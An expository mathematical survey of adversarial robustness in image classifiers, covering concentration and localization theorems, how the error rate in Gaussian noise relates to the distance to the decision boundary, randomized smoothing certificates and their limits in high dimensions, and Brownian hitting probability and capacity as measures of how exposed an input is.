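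Their answer was the condition mentioned earlier, that at least one class must have most of its probability in a very small volume. To prove it, suppose that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its edge, and that some classifier is correct on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs even after l2 changes of up to $\epsilon$. For at least one class, the fraction of vulnerable inputs is then no more than $\delta$. Let $A$ be the region that gets this class's label, and let $A^{-\epsilon}$ be the part of $A$ that is at least $\epsilon$ from its edge. The safe inputs of the class all lie in $A^{-\epsilon}$. Expanding $A^{-\epsilon}$ by $\epsilon$ keeps it inside $A$, so by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality

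$$\mathrm{vol}(A)^{1/n} \geq \mathrm{vol}(A^{-\epsilon})^{1/n} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{vol}(B)^{1/n},$$

where $B$ is the ball of radius 1. Since $A$ fits into $B$, we can replace $\mathrm{vol}(B)$ with $\mathrm{vol}(A)$, and it follows that

$$\mathrm{vol}(A^{-\epsilon}) \leq (1-\epsilon)^n\,\mathrm{vol}(A) \leq e^{-n\epsilon}\,\mathrm{vol}(A).$$

For $n = 3072$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the safe part fills at most $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of the region. High-dimensional data easily meet conditions this strict, as the class limited to the lower half of the brightness range did.

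Since small volume alone is not enough, Pal and colleagues added a separation condition. Suppose that each class $k$ has a set $S_k$ that contains all but a fraction $\delta$ of the class's inputs, and that at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the class's inputs lie within $2\epsilon$ of another class's set. Then some classifier is wrong on at most $\delta + \gamma$ of inputs under changes of up to $\epsilon$. This classifier gives label $k$ to every point that is within $\epsilon$ of $S_k$ and more than $\epsilon$ from every other set. An input that lies in $S_k$ and is more than $2\epsilon$ from every other set stays in this region under any change of up to $\epsilon$.

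The proof uses the separation of the sets but not their volume. Separation makes a robust classifier possible, and small volume is a consequence of robustness, as the first theorem shows. A separation of $\epsilon$ instead of $2\epsilon$ is not enough in general, although Pal and colleagues thought it might be with a better construction. If two classes each consist of a single point and the points are $1.5\epsilon$ apart, the midpoint argument above rules out a robust classifier.

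### Do these results contradict the impossibility theorems?

Pal and colleagues answered this question with an example on the unit sphere. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with all distances up to 0.1 equally likely. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common. The classifier gives label 1 to every point within 0.1 of the fixed point. An adversary who can move points by up to 0.01 along the surface can fool it on a tenth of class 1. In high dimensions, almost none of class 2 lies near the fixed point, so the total error rate under attack is about 5 percent.

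Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere gives no useful bound for either class because this example does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The density of class 1 is infinite at the fixed point. Class 2 has a low density, but its label covers more than half of the sphere, and the theorem applies only to labels that cover at most half.

The theorems that start from the error rate hold in full here, because class 2 is almost uniform on the sphere and Lévy's inequality therefore applies to it. In 500 dimensions, if a classifier for this task mislabels a region containing 1 percent of class 2, then half of class 2 lies within about 0.1 of that region. The robust classifier is exempt only because it makes no errors on class 2.

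Two different properties have been called concentration. To avoid confusion, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, renamed the small-volume property "localization". Their example is a uniform distribution on the cube $[0,a]^n$, which becomes more localized as $a$ shrinks because its volume is $a^n$. But if we measure distance by the number of changed coordinates, its concentration function has the same bound, $2e^{-t^2/n}$, for every $a$. So a class can be localized and still have almost all its inputs close to any sizeable error region. If images are localized, the assumption behind the cube theorem fails, but the assumption behind the theorems on error rates may still hold. The estimates of $h$ are the relevant evidence for that second assumption.

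The same paper proves that if a classifier withstands arbitrary changes to any $k$ coordinates, some class must have most of its probability in a set of volume at most $Ce^{-k^2/n}$, where $C$ depends on the classifier. Pal and colleagues inferred that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, must be localized because people can ignore a few altered pixels, but they added that the strength of the localization is unknown. The theorem implies almost nothing when only a few pixels change. A colour image of $224 \times 224$ pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values, so the exponential factor is 0.999 for $k = 10$ and falls to 0.01 only when $k$ reaches about 830.

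It is also uncertain whether natural images are separated enough. The 2023 paper argues that a slightly altered cat does not look like a dog, which is plausible but not a measurement. The paper also computes separations between the CIFAR-10 test images. These separations prove that a robust classifier exists for those 10,000 images, but any finite set of distinct images has gaps between its classes, and the gaps in the full distribution may be smaller.

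The existence theorem does not provide a way to train the classifier either. Pal and colleagues could construct one when the classes lie near flat, low-dimensional subspaces. Their method writes an input as a combination of a few training images and takes the majority label among them. It classified about 97 percent of MNIST digits correctly, but they expected many real datasets to lack this structure. In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, image classes became more localized as resolution increased, but smaller changes per pixel were enough to fool the trained networks, so greater localization alone did not make them robust.

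## What does a classifier's error rate under random noise say about the distance to its boundary?

If we add Gaussian noise to a single image, we know how the noisy copies are distributed, so we don't need to estimate the distribution of photographs. We can then count how many of the copies a network misclassifies.

For a linear classifier with two labels, this count determines the distance to the boundary. Let $x_0$ be a correctly classified image at distance $d$ from the boundary. A noisy copy is an error when the noise's component towards the boundary, which has standard deviation $\sigma$, exceeds $d$. The error rate is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, which gives

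$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If the error rate is 1 percent at $\sigma = 0.1$, the boundary is 0.23 from the image. On CIFAR-10, noise of this size has a typical length of 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is about 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues asked whether neural networks, whose boundaries can curve, follow the same rule, and tested five of them. Three classify CIFAR-10 images: an ordinary network, one trained with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.4$, and the adversarially trained network released by Mądry and colleagues. The other two classify ImageNet photographs, one trained with noise and one without.

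### Noisy copies lie almost as far from errors as they can

The first comparison uses the noisy-copy distance, which is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. To estimate this distance, Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy. They did this once with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.1, and once with $\sigma$ chosen for each image so that the classifier misclassified 1 percent of its copies.

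All five networks came close to the largest distance that the inequality allows. If PGD did not overestimate the distances by much, the nearest errors can be much further away only if the error rate falls, as on the spheres task. Consistent with this, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased the distance from noisy copies to the nearest error mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

### How well a half-space predicts the distance from a clean image

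The second comparison starts from the clean image, where the inequality gives no such limit. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies and compared it with the distance at which PGD found an error. With a flat boundary, the distance would be 2.33 times the noise level. Most of the results, plotted as medians over groups of 50 images, were close to this ratio. They concluded that explaining why adversarial examples are so close doesn't require assuming that the boundary has strange properties.

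The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than its noise level predicts. Adversarial training and noise training both raised the noise level and the distance to errors, but noise training raised the noise level more and adversarial training raised the distance more. The two would rise in proportion if every boundary were flat, so adversarial training must also have changed the boundary's shape.

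Two-dimensional slices through the input space give a more direct view. Each slice contains a clean image, an error that random noise had produced, and an error that PGD had found. In one CIFAR-10 slice, both errors belonged to a single region with a nearly straight edge. PGD's error was 0.159 from the image, while the half-space formula predicted 0.081. (The caption gives an error rate of 0.21 percent at $\sigma = 0.04$, but a prediction of 0.081 corresponds to 2.1 percent. At 0.21 percent, the formula gives 0.115.)

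A slice of input space through an ImageNet picture of a panda shows how the half-space prediction can fail. The classifier labelled one in a thousand noisy copies a miniature poodle. If the boundary with that label were flat, this rate would put it at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the label succeeded at 0.189. But an attack allowed any wrong label changed the prediction to indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Each wrong label has its own boundary, so a half-space fitted to one label's errors may be much farther away than the boundary with another label.

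Ford and colleagues also ran a test that needs no gradients. They added noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ to one image many times and averaged the noisy copies that the network misclassified. These copies were typically 2.77 from the image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network misclassified it too. The same would happen if the errors filled a half-space. Averaging would cancel the noise parallel to the boundary and keep the perpendicular component that all the errors share. The average would still be an error, because an average of points in a half-space is always in that half-space.

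### Training on noise, and defences that failed

If errors in noise mean that the boundary is close to the image, a network must make extremely few of them to be robust. Ford and colleagues could change an ImageNet photograph by a distance of 5 with almost no visible effect. For a flat boundary to be that far from the photograph, the error rate in noise with $\sigma = 0.6$ would have to be about $4 \times 10^{-17}$.

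Current training falls far short of this because robustness to noise does not carry over fully to new images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9 percent of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5 percent of noisy test images. Even for a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40 percent of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under noise. If the decision boundary were flat, it would lie within 0.31 of each of those images.

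The link also lets us check proposed defences with little computation. A defence that moves a roughly flat boundary farther from the inputs must reduce errors in noise, and we can measure those errors without running an attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, denoising, and random resizing of the input, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these methods only made the gradient useless to an attacker, so standard attacks failed to find errors that were still there.

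The check can also reject a network that resists small changes. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network withstands large l-infinity changes, but in Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.3$ its accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. When random pixels turned black or white, the accuracies were 27.5 and 81.4 percent. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to compare each pixel with a threshold, which works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. The resulting boundary is far from flat. If the threshold is 0.5, changing every pixel by 0.3 does not move a black or white pixel across it, but Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ pushes about 5 percent of the pixels across.

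Other kinds of image corruption don't follow the rule either. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped against most types of noise and blur, but on images with severely reduced contrast it lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 percent.

### An error set that surrounds the image

Noisy copies of an image lie near a sphere centred on the clean image, so the clean image can be much further from the nearest error than a typical copy is.

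Suppose that a classifier is right everywhere within some radius $R$ of the image and wrong everywhere outside it, with $n = 3072$, $\sigma = 0.1$, and $R$ chosen so that 1 percent of the noisy copies are errors. The squared length of the noise, divided by $\sigma^2$, has a chi-squared distribution with 3072 degrees of freedom, whose 99th percentile is 3257. This gives $R = 0.1\sqrt{3257} \approx 5.71$. The clean image is therefore 5.71 from the nearest error, 25 times as far as with a flat boundary and the same error rate. But the noise has a median length of 5.54, which puts the median copy only about 0.165 from the edge, so the theorem's limit of 0.23 holds for the copies but not for the image.

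This sphere is the extreme case. If every error were further than 5.71 from the clean image, fewer than 1 percent of the noisy copies could land on one. An error rate of 1 percent therefore implies that some error lies within 5.71 of the image, and this is the best upper bound on the distance that follows from the error rate alone. The error rate gives no lower bound, because a tiny ball of errors right next to the image would hardly change it.

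Measuring the error rate at a second noise level would distinguish the sphere from a flat boundary. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.105 increases the error rate from 1 to 1.3 percent if the boundary is flat, but to about 93 percent if it is the sphere, because nearly all the copies then fall outside the sphere.

### Semi-random noise and curvature

The claim about clean images therefore depends on the boundary being nearly flat around them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how flat it needs to be. They used semi-random noise, which lies between random noise and a full attack. They draw a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, and the adversary picks the shortest change within it that alters the label. With $m = n$ this is an ordinary attack, and with $m = 1$ the adversary can only move along one random line.

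If the boundary is flat, an adversary confined to a random $m$-dimensional subspace can use only the part of the boundary's perpendicular direction that lies in that subspace. A random unit vector has a mean squared coordinate of $1/n$, so its projection onto $m$ dimensions has length about $\sqrt{m/n}$. The shortest change within the subspace that reaches the boundary is therefore about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the full adversarial distance $r$. With 1 percent of the dimensions, the adversary needs a change only about ten times as long as with all of them.

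To extend this to curved boundaries, Fawzi and his co-authors measured curvature with balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side, and do the same for the other side. Let $q$ be the smallest radius that occurs anywhere along the boundary. The curvature is $\kappa = 1/q$, which is zero for a flat boundary and $1/R$ for a sphere of radius $R$. If

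$$\kappa r \leq \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\,\frac{m}{n},$$

where $\zeta$ is a constant that depends on $m$ and on the desired confidence, the shortest change in the subspace is still close to $\sqrt{n/m}\,r$.

With $n = 3072$ and $m = 250$, the condition requires $q$ to be at least 79 times $r$. If it holds, the theorem guarantees for two classes that, with at least 80 percent probability, the shortest change in the subspace is between 2.8 and 5.7 times $r$. For a flat boundary, it would be about 3.5 times $r$. The enclosing sphere doesn't meet the condition because it has $q = r$, which is 79 times too small.

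For a single random direction the theorem is much weaker. At the same confidence, $\zeta$ rises from 1.3 to about 1,100, and $q$ must be at least 17 million times $r$.

The experiments suggest that real boundaries behave like flat ones well beyond what the theorem covers. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks of the time, two small ones trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones trained on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the shortest change in the whole space and in a random subspace. The table gives the length measured in the subspace divided by the prediction $\sqrt{n/m}\,r$, with the standard deviation across images.

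| Network | $m = n/4$ | $m = n/36$ | $m = n/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

These distances are measured from clean images, so they bear directly on the question the isoperimetric theorem leaves open. If the networks' errors had surrounded each image like a sphere, the distance would have been the same in every subspace, and the ratio for $m = n/100$ would have been 0.1.

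Fawzi and colleagues did not estimate the curvature $\kappa$, because it depends on the most sharply curved point of the whole boundary. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the input space, each containing the shortest adversarial change and one random direction. The boundaries in these slices were nearly straight except at corners where the regions of two wrong labels met. The theorem allows such corners because it treats each pair of classes separately. Random slices could still miss a few strongly curved directions among thousands. The case for clean images therefore rests on measurements of particular networks, and the MNIST network shows that training can produce an exception.

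### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses noise to build a smoothed classifier $g$ from any base classifier $f$. The classifier $g$ gives $x$ the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of $x$. Earlier work had proved that $g$ resists small changes to $x$, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius around $x$ within which the probabilities of $f$'s labels under noise guarantee that $g$'s label stays the same.

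Suppose there are two labels and $f$ gives label A to a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$. If an adversary moves $x$ by $\delta$, the noise is centred at $x + \delta$ instead, and the label of $g$ stays the same if $f$ still gives A to more than half of the noisy copies. We know nothing about $f$ except $p$, so we need to consider the worst case, in which the region where $f$ gives A has probability $p$ under the noise around $x$ and the least possible probability under the noise around $x + \delta$.

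At a point $z$, the density of the shifted noise divided by the density of the original noise is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst region for A consists of the points where the ratio is lowest, since these lose the most probability when the noise moves. Replacing any of them with other points of equal original probability can only raise the probability after the shift. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) The worst region is therefore a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the shift the boundary is closer by $\|\delta\|$, so the probability of A is

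$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This exceeds one half when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With more than two labels, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up. The radius is then $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$.

These probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any perturbation $\delta$ longer than the certified radius, some half-space classifier has the same probabilities at $x$ but a different label at $x + \delta$. If $f$ is linear with two labels, smoothing leaves it unchanged, and the certified radius equals the distance from $x$ to its boundary.

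### Why the same formula gives an upper and a lower bound

With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the certified radius is 0.23, which equals the isoperimetric limit for an error rate of 1 percent. The certified radius is a lower bound and the isoperimetric limit is an upper bound, and both are tight for half-spaces.

Let $E$ be the error set of $f$ around the image, with probability $\mu$ under the noise. Moving the noise by $\delta$ has the same effect as moving $E$ by $-\delta$, and the moved set $E - \delta$ lies inside the expansion of $E$ by $\|\delta\|$. The two theorems fit between these sets:

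$$P(E - \delta) \;\leq\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right) \;\leq\; P\big(E_{\|\delta\|}\big).$$

The left-hand inequality is one half of a two-sided comparison that *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) starts from, and the right-hand one is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among sets with the same initial probability, a half-space gains the most probability when shifted in one direction and the least when expanded in every direction. Shifting a half-space straight towards the image is the same as expanding it, so both inequalities are equalities for half-spaces.

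The next table applies this to the two earlier examples, with an error rate of 1 percent at $\sigma = 0.1$ in 3072 dimensions.

| Distance | Flat boundary | Enclosing sphere | What the error rate proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image to nearest error of $f$ | 0.23 | 5.71 | At most 5.71 |
| Median noisy copy to nearest error of $f$ | 0.23 | 0.165 | At most 0.23 |
| Clean image to nearest error of $g$ | 0.23 | 1.36 | At least 0.23 |

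The certificate applies only to $g$. The original classifier $f$ may misclassify the image itself, or a point 0.001 away, while $g$ is provably right within 0.23. In the sphere example, smoothing brings the boundary closer. $f$ makes no error until the image has moved by 5.71, but $g$ changes its label after 1.36, because more than half of the image's noisy copies then fall outside the sphere.

### What a certificate costs

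For a neural network, nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability with 99.9 percent confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this limit is about 0.99993, and the certified radius is $3.8\sigma$. Certifying $4\sigma$ would take about 220,000 copies, even if they all did. At 100,000 copies per image, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026).

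A larger $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given $p$ but makes the images harder to recognise. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57 percent at 0.5 and 44 percent at 1. The base network also usually has to train on noisy images, since it would otherwise misclassify most of them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes this requirement as a main practical drawback, because it rules out certifying an existing network without retraining it.

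The noise needed to certify a given radius also depends on dimension. The noise has length $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ but the certified radius is at best about $4\sigma$, a mismatch that *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out. For CIFAR-10, the classifier has to cope with noise about 14 times as long as the largest change it can certify. But Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. Repeating each pixel in a $b \times b$ block allows $\sigma$ and the certified radius to be $b$ times as large, by the same block-averaging argument that Shafahi and colleagues used for enlarged digits.

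The formula also fails if we discard some of the noisy copies before counting the votes. Khilji and colleagues give an example on a line with $\sigma = 1$, where the classifier discards every copy between $-1$ and $1$. Copies below $-1$ get label 0, and copies above $1$ get label 1. At the input $-0.1$, label 0 has 57.6 percent of the remaining votes, which would give a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. The total has to include the discarded copies, so that the two labels have probabilities of 18.4 and 13.6 percent and the formula gives exactly 0.1. Leaving them out does no harm if the region of kept copies is convex.

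### Why smoothing gives weak l-infinity certificates

The l-infinity distance to a boundary can be as small as the l2 distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which happens when the boundary is flat and has equal weights. An l2 certificate therefore has to shrink by that factor to cover l-infinity changes. For CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.23 becomes 0.0042, or about one brightness step out of 255, while the usual limit is 8 steps.

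Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other distances better. Three papers from 2020 proved that for l-infinity the gain can be no more than a constant factor. The simplest argument, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, covers any symmetric noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. Take a classifier that only looks at the sum of the coordinates. The noise in this sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so by Chebyshev's inequality a threshold that it exceeds 1 percent of the time can be at most $7.1\sigma\sqrt{n}$ away. An adversary who changes every coordinate by $\epsilon$ moves the sum by $n\epsilon$ and reaches the threshold at

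$$\epsilon \leq \frac{7.1\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

At the same error rate, Gaussian noise certifies a radius of $2.33\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so no noise of this kind can certify a radius more than about three times as large. Noise drawn uniformly from a cube is much worse, because the largest radius it can certify is proportional to $\sigma/n$.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independent coordinates. They considered any noise that guarantees an l-infinity radius $\epsilon$ for every base classifier whenever the top two labels' probabilities differ by more than $\delta$. Its mean squared size per coordinate must be at least

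$$\frac{\epsilon^2 n}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}.$$

For colour images of $224 \times 224$ pixels, a radius of $8/255$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the noise must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.61 per pixel value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 18. The true minimum lies between the two, but both values grow like $\sqrt{n}$, so for large enough images the noise obscures the picture.

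The most general limit on certified radii holds even when the noise distribution changes from input to input. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, assumed only that some smoothed classifier can distinguish distant inputs. Under that assumption, if a certificate uses only the label probabilities at the input, its l-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the input dimension, and its l2 radius cannot grow with $n$. The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions and shows that no such map can preserve l-infinity distances well in high dimension.

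A certificate can avoid these limits by using more information about the base classifier. Yang and colleagues mention a method that computes many more statistics of the classifier's output, but it was about 100 times slower. Another approach, double sampling, also measures the label probabilities under a second noise distribution. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), it can certify l2 radii that grow like $\sqrt{n}$. For example, the enclosing sphere has the same error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ as a flat boundary 0.23 away. At $\sigma = 0.095$, the flat boundary would still cause errors in 0.7 percent of copies, but the sphere would cause practically none, so the second measurement rules out the half-space that limits the ordinary certificate.

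## What do capacity and Brownian hitting probability add to distance?

The error rate under Gaussian noise depends only on where the noisy copies land, and the distance to the boundary only on the nearest error, so neither measures how much of the boundary surrounds an input. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.23 from one CIFAR-10 image, and a spherical boundary of radius 0.23 is centered on another. The two images are equally far from an error, but a random change is far more likely to take the second one across its boundary. *Heating Up Decision Boundaries* (Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee, 2021) proposed measuring how exposed an input is with a particle that starts at the input and moves at random.

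### Brownian motion

The particle follows a Brownian motion, which Mörters's lecture notes describe as the large-scale picture of a particle that keeps receiving small random displacements. In the standard version, the path is continuous, movements in separate periods are independent, and the displacement over a time $t$ is Gaussian with variance $t$ in each coordinate. The particle's position at time $t$ is therefore its starting point plus Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \sqrt{t}$, and its typical distance from the start is $\sqrt{nt}$. With $t = 0.01$ and $n = 3072$, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the typical distance is 5.54, as in the earlier noise examples.

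The hitting probability $\psi(x,t)$ is the probability that a Brownian path starting at $x$ enters the error set $E$ by time $t$. A path that ends in $E$ has entered it, so $\psi$ is at least the error rate under noise with $\sigma = \sqrt{t}$. $\psi$ can be much higher than this error rate because a path may enter $E$ and leave before time $t$.

For a flat boundary at distance $d$, only the motion perpendicular to the boundary matters. Once a path has reached the boundary, it is equally likely to end on either side, so exactly half of the paths that hit the boundary end beyond it. This is the reflection principle, and it gives

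$$\psi = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{t}}\right).$$

At $d = 0.23$ and $t = 0.01$, 1 percent of the noisy copies are errors and 2 percent of the paths hit the boundary. For the image inside the small sphere, the hitting probability $\psi$ is nearly 100 percent. The particle's distance from its start grows like $\sqrt{ns}$ with the elapsed time $s$, so it reaches 0.23 after about 1/570 of the available time.

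### Why the hitting probability is a temperature

Suppose that everything outside the error set starts at temperature 0, and from then on a heater holds the decision boundary at temperature 1. The temperature $u$ obeys the heat equation

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \tfrac12 \Delta u,$$

where $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $u$ in all $n$ directions. Georgiev and his co-authors used the fact that the temperature of an input at time $t$ equals its hitting probability.

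To see why, we can give the particle a little extra time $h$. It first takes a small Gaussian step and then has time $t$ left, so $\psi(x, t+h)$ is the average of $\psi(\cdot, t)$ over the points the step can reach. When we expand $\psi$ around $x$, the first-order terms average to zero and the second-order terms average to $\frac{h}{2}\Delta\psi$. Dividing by $h$ gives the heat equation. The boundary and initial conditions also match. A particle that starts on the boundary has already hit it, so $\psi = 1$ there. A particle that starts elsewhere has not hit it at time $0$, so $\psi = 0$ at that time. These conditions determine the solution, so the two quantities are equal. This is a special case of the Feynman–Kac formula.

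Solving the heat equation directly is infeasible in 3072 dimensions, and nobody knows in advance where a network's boundary lies. However, the Lamarr Institute's *Robust or vulnerable* explains that the emitter and the receiver of the heat can swap roles. We can therefore send simulated particles out from the image, run the network on each particle's position after every small step, and count the paths that reach a wrong label.

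### Capacity

The hitting probability depends on the starting point and on the time allowed. Capacity describes the set alone. For a closed, bounded set $K$ in three or more dimensions,

$$\mathrm{Cap}(K) = \inf_\eta \int |\nabla \eta|^2\,dx,$$

where $\eta$ ranges over smooth functions that equal 1 on $K$ and 0 far away. We can read $\eta$ as a temperature. The function with the smallest integral is the steady state around a body held at temperature 1, and the integral is the rate at which the body gives off heat.

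For a ball of radius $a$, the function that minimises the energy in the definition of capacity is $(a/|x|)^{n-2}$ outside the ball, where $|x|$ is the distance from the centre. The ball's capacity is $(n-2)\,\omega_n a^{n-2}$, where $\omega_n$ is the surface area of the unit sphere. In three dimensions this is $4\pi a$. The same function gives the probability that a Brownian particle starting at $x$ ever hits the ball. In three dimensions, a particle that starts ten radii from the centre hits the ball with probability $1/10$.

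Capacity measures how likely a Brownian particle starting far away is to hit a set (*Extremal geometry of a Brownian porous medium*, 2012). Kakutani showed in 1944 that the particle can hit a set with positive probability exactly when the set has positive capacity. For a fixed starting point, *Martin Capacity for Markov Chains* estimates the probability of ever hitting the set to within a factor of two, using a modified capacity that accounts for each point's distance from the start.

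Some very large sets have zero capacity, which means a Brownian particle never hits them. Examples are a line in three dimensions and a flat 3070-dimensional subspace in 3072 dimensions. Given enough time, the particle is certain to hit a hyperplane, which has 3071 dimensions in the second case.

Surface area alone doesn't determine how likely a Brownian particle is to hit a surface. Georgiev and colleagues compare a book lying flat open with the same book half closed. The area of the pages doesn't change, but a particle is less likely to hit the half-closed book because its pages partly shield each other.

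### From volume to hitting probability

The isocapacitory bound uses an error set's hitting probability to limit how large the set can be. The particle gets about $r = \sqrt{nt}$ away from the input. From here on, $E$ is the part of the error set inside the ball of radius $r$ around the input, and $\mu$ is the fraction of the ball that $E$ fills.

The first ingredient is an inequality in Maz'ya's work on capacity: of all sets with a given volume, a ball has the smallest capacity. (*The sharp quantitative isocapacitary inequality* (2019) adds that a set with nearly the smallest capacity must be nearly a ball.) A ball with the same volume as $E$ has radius $r\mu^{1/n}$, so

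$$\mathrm{Cap}(E) \;\geq\; (n-2)\,\omega_n\, r^{n-2}\mu^{(n-2)/n}.$$

The second ingredient comes from Grigor'yan and Saloff-Coste (2001), in *Hitting probabilities for Brownian motion on Riemannian manifolds*. Let $p(s,x,y)$ be the probability density of finding the particle at $y$ after time $s$. The probability of ever hitting $E$ equals the integral of $p$ over all times and over the equilibrium measure of $E$, a distribution of total mass $\mathrm{Cap}(E)$ on the surface of $E$. Grigor'yan and Saloff-Coste proved that stopping the time integral at $t$ gives a lower bound on the probability of a hit by time $t$. Replacing $p$ by its smallest value on the surface gives

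$$\psi \;\geq\; \mathrm{Cap}(E)\int_0^t \min_{y \in \partial E} p(s,x,y)\,ds.$$

Every point of $E$ is at most $r$ from $x$, so $p$ is at least $(4\pi s)^{-n/2}e^{-r^2/4s}$. Substituting $z = r^2/4s$ turns the integral into an incomplete gamma function, $\Gamma(a,b) = \int_b^\infty z^{a-1}e^{-z}dz$. The powers of $r$ and $\pi$ cancel, and with $r^2 = nt$ we get

$$\mu \leq c_n\,\psi^{\,n/(n-2)}, \qquad c_n = \left(\frac{\Gamma(\frac n2 - 1)}{\Gamma(\frac n2 - 1, \frac n4)}\right)^{n/(n-2)}.$$

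The constant is about 93 for $n = 3$ and practically 1 for $n = 3072$.

These values need correcting because the paper mixes two time scales. The formula for $p$ above assumes the Brownian motion used by Grigor'yan and Saloff-Coste, which has variance $2t$ in each coordinate. Georgiev and colleagues define Brownian motion with variance $t$ and choose $r$ to match. Their slower particle needs twice as long to spread as far, so $n/4$ in the formula should be $n/2$. This change raises the constant to about 1,730 for $n = 3$ and to 2.06 for $n = 3072$.

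A simple example shows that the correction is necessary. If the errors fill only the outermost thousandth of the ball's radius, then in 3072 dimensions they occupy 95 percent of the ball's volume, but the standard particle reaches them in only about 54 percent of cases. A constant of 1 would require it to reach them in at least 95 percent of cases.

In three dimensions, the corrected bound is $\mu \leq (12\psi)^3$. It is uninformative when $\psi$ is above about 8 percent, but when $\psi = 2\%$ it limits the error set to 1.4 percent of the ball.

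In 3072 dimensions we can get the same result without capacity. By symmetry, the particle first reaches any sphere around $x$ at a uniformly random point. If errors fill a share $\mu$ of the ball, they cover at least a share $\mu$ of one of the spheres that make up the ball. About half of all paths reach distance $r$ from $x$ in the time allowed, crossing every smaller sphere on the way. So $\psi$ is at least about $\mu/2$, which is slightly better than the corrected bound. For image-sized inputs, the inequality therefore adds little to the fact that a path landing in a set has hit it.

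### Isocapacitory saturation

The bound may be weak, but the two quantities in it are still worth comparing. Georgiev and colleagues defined the isocapacitory saturation as

$$\tau = \frac{\psi^{\,n/(n-2)}}{\mu}.$$

A high value means the error set is easy to hit relative to its volume. They expected high values for thin regions with a large surface and lower values for thick, compact ones.

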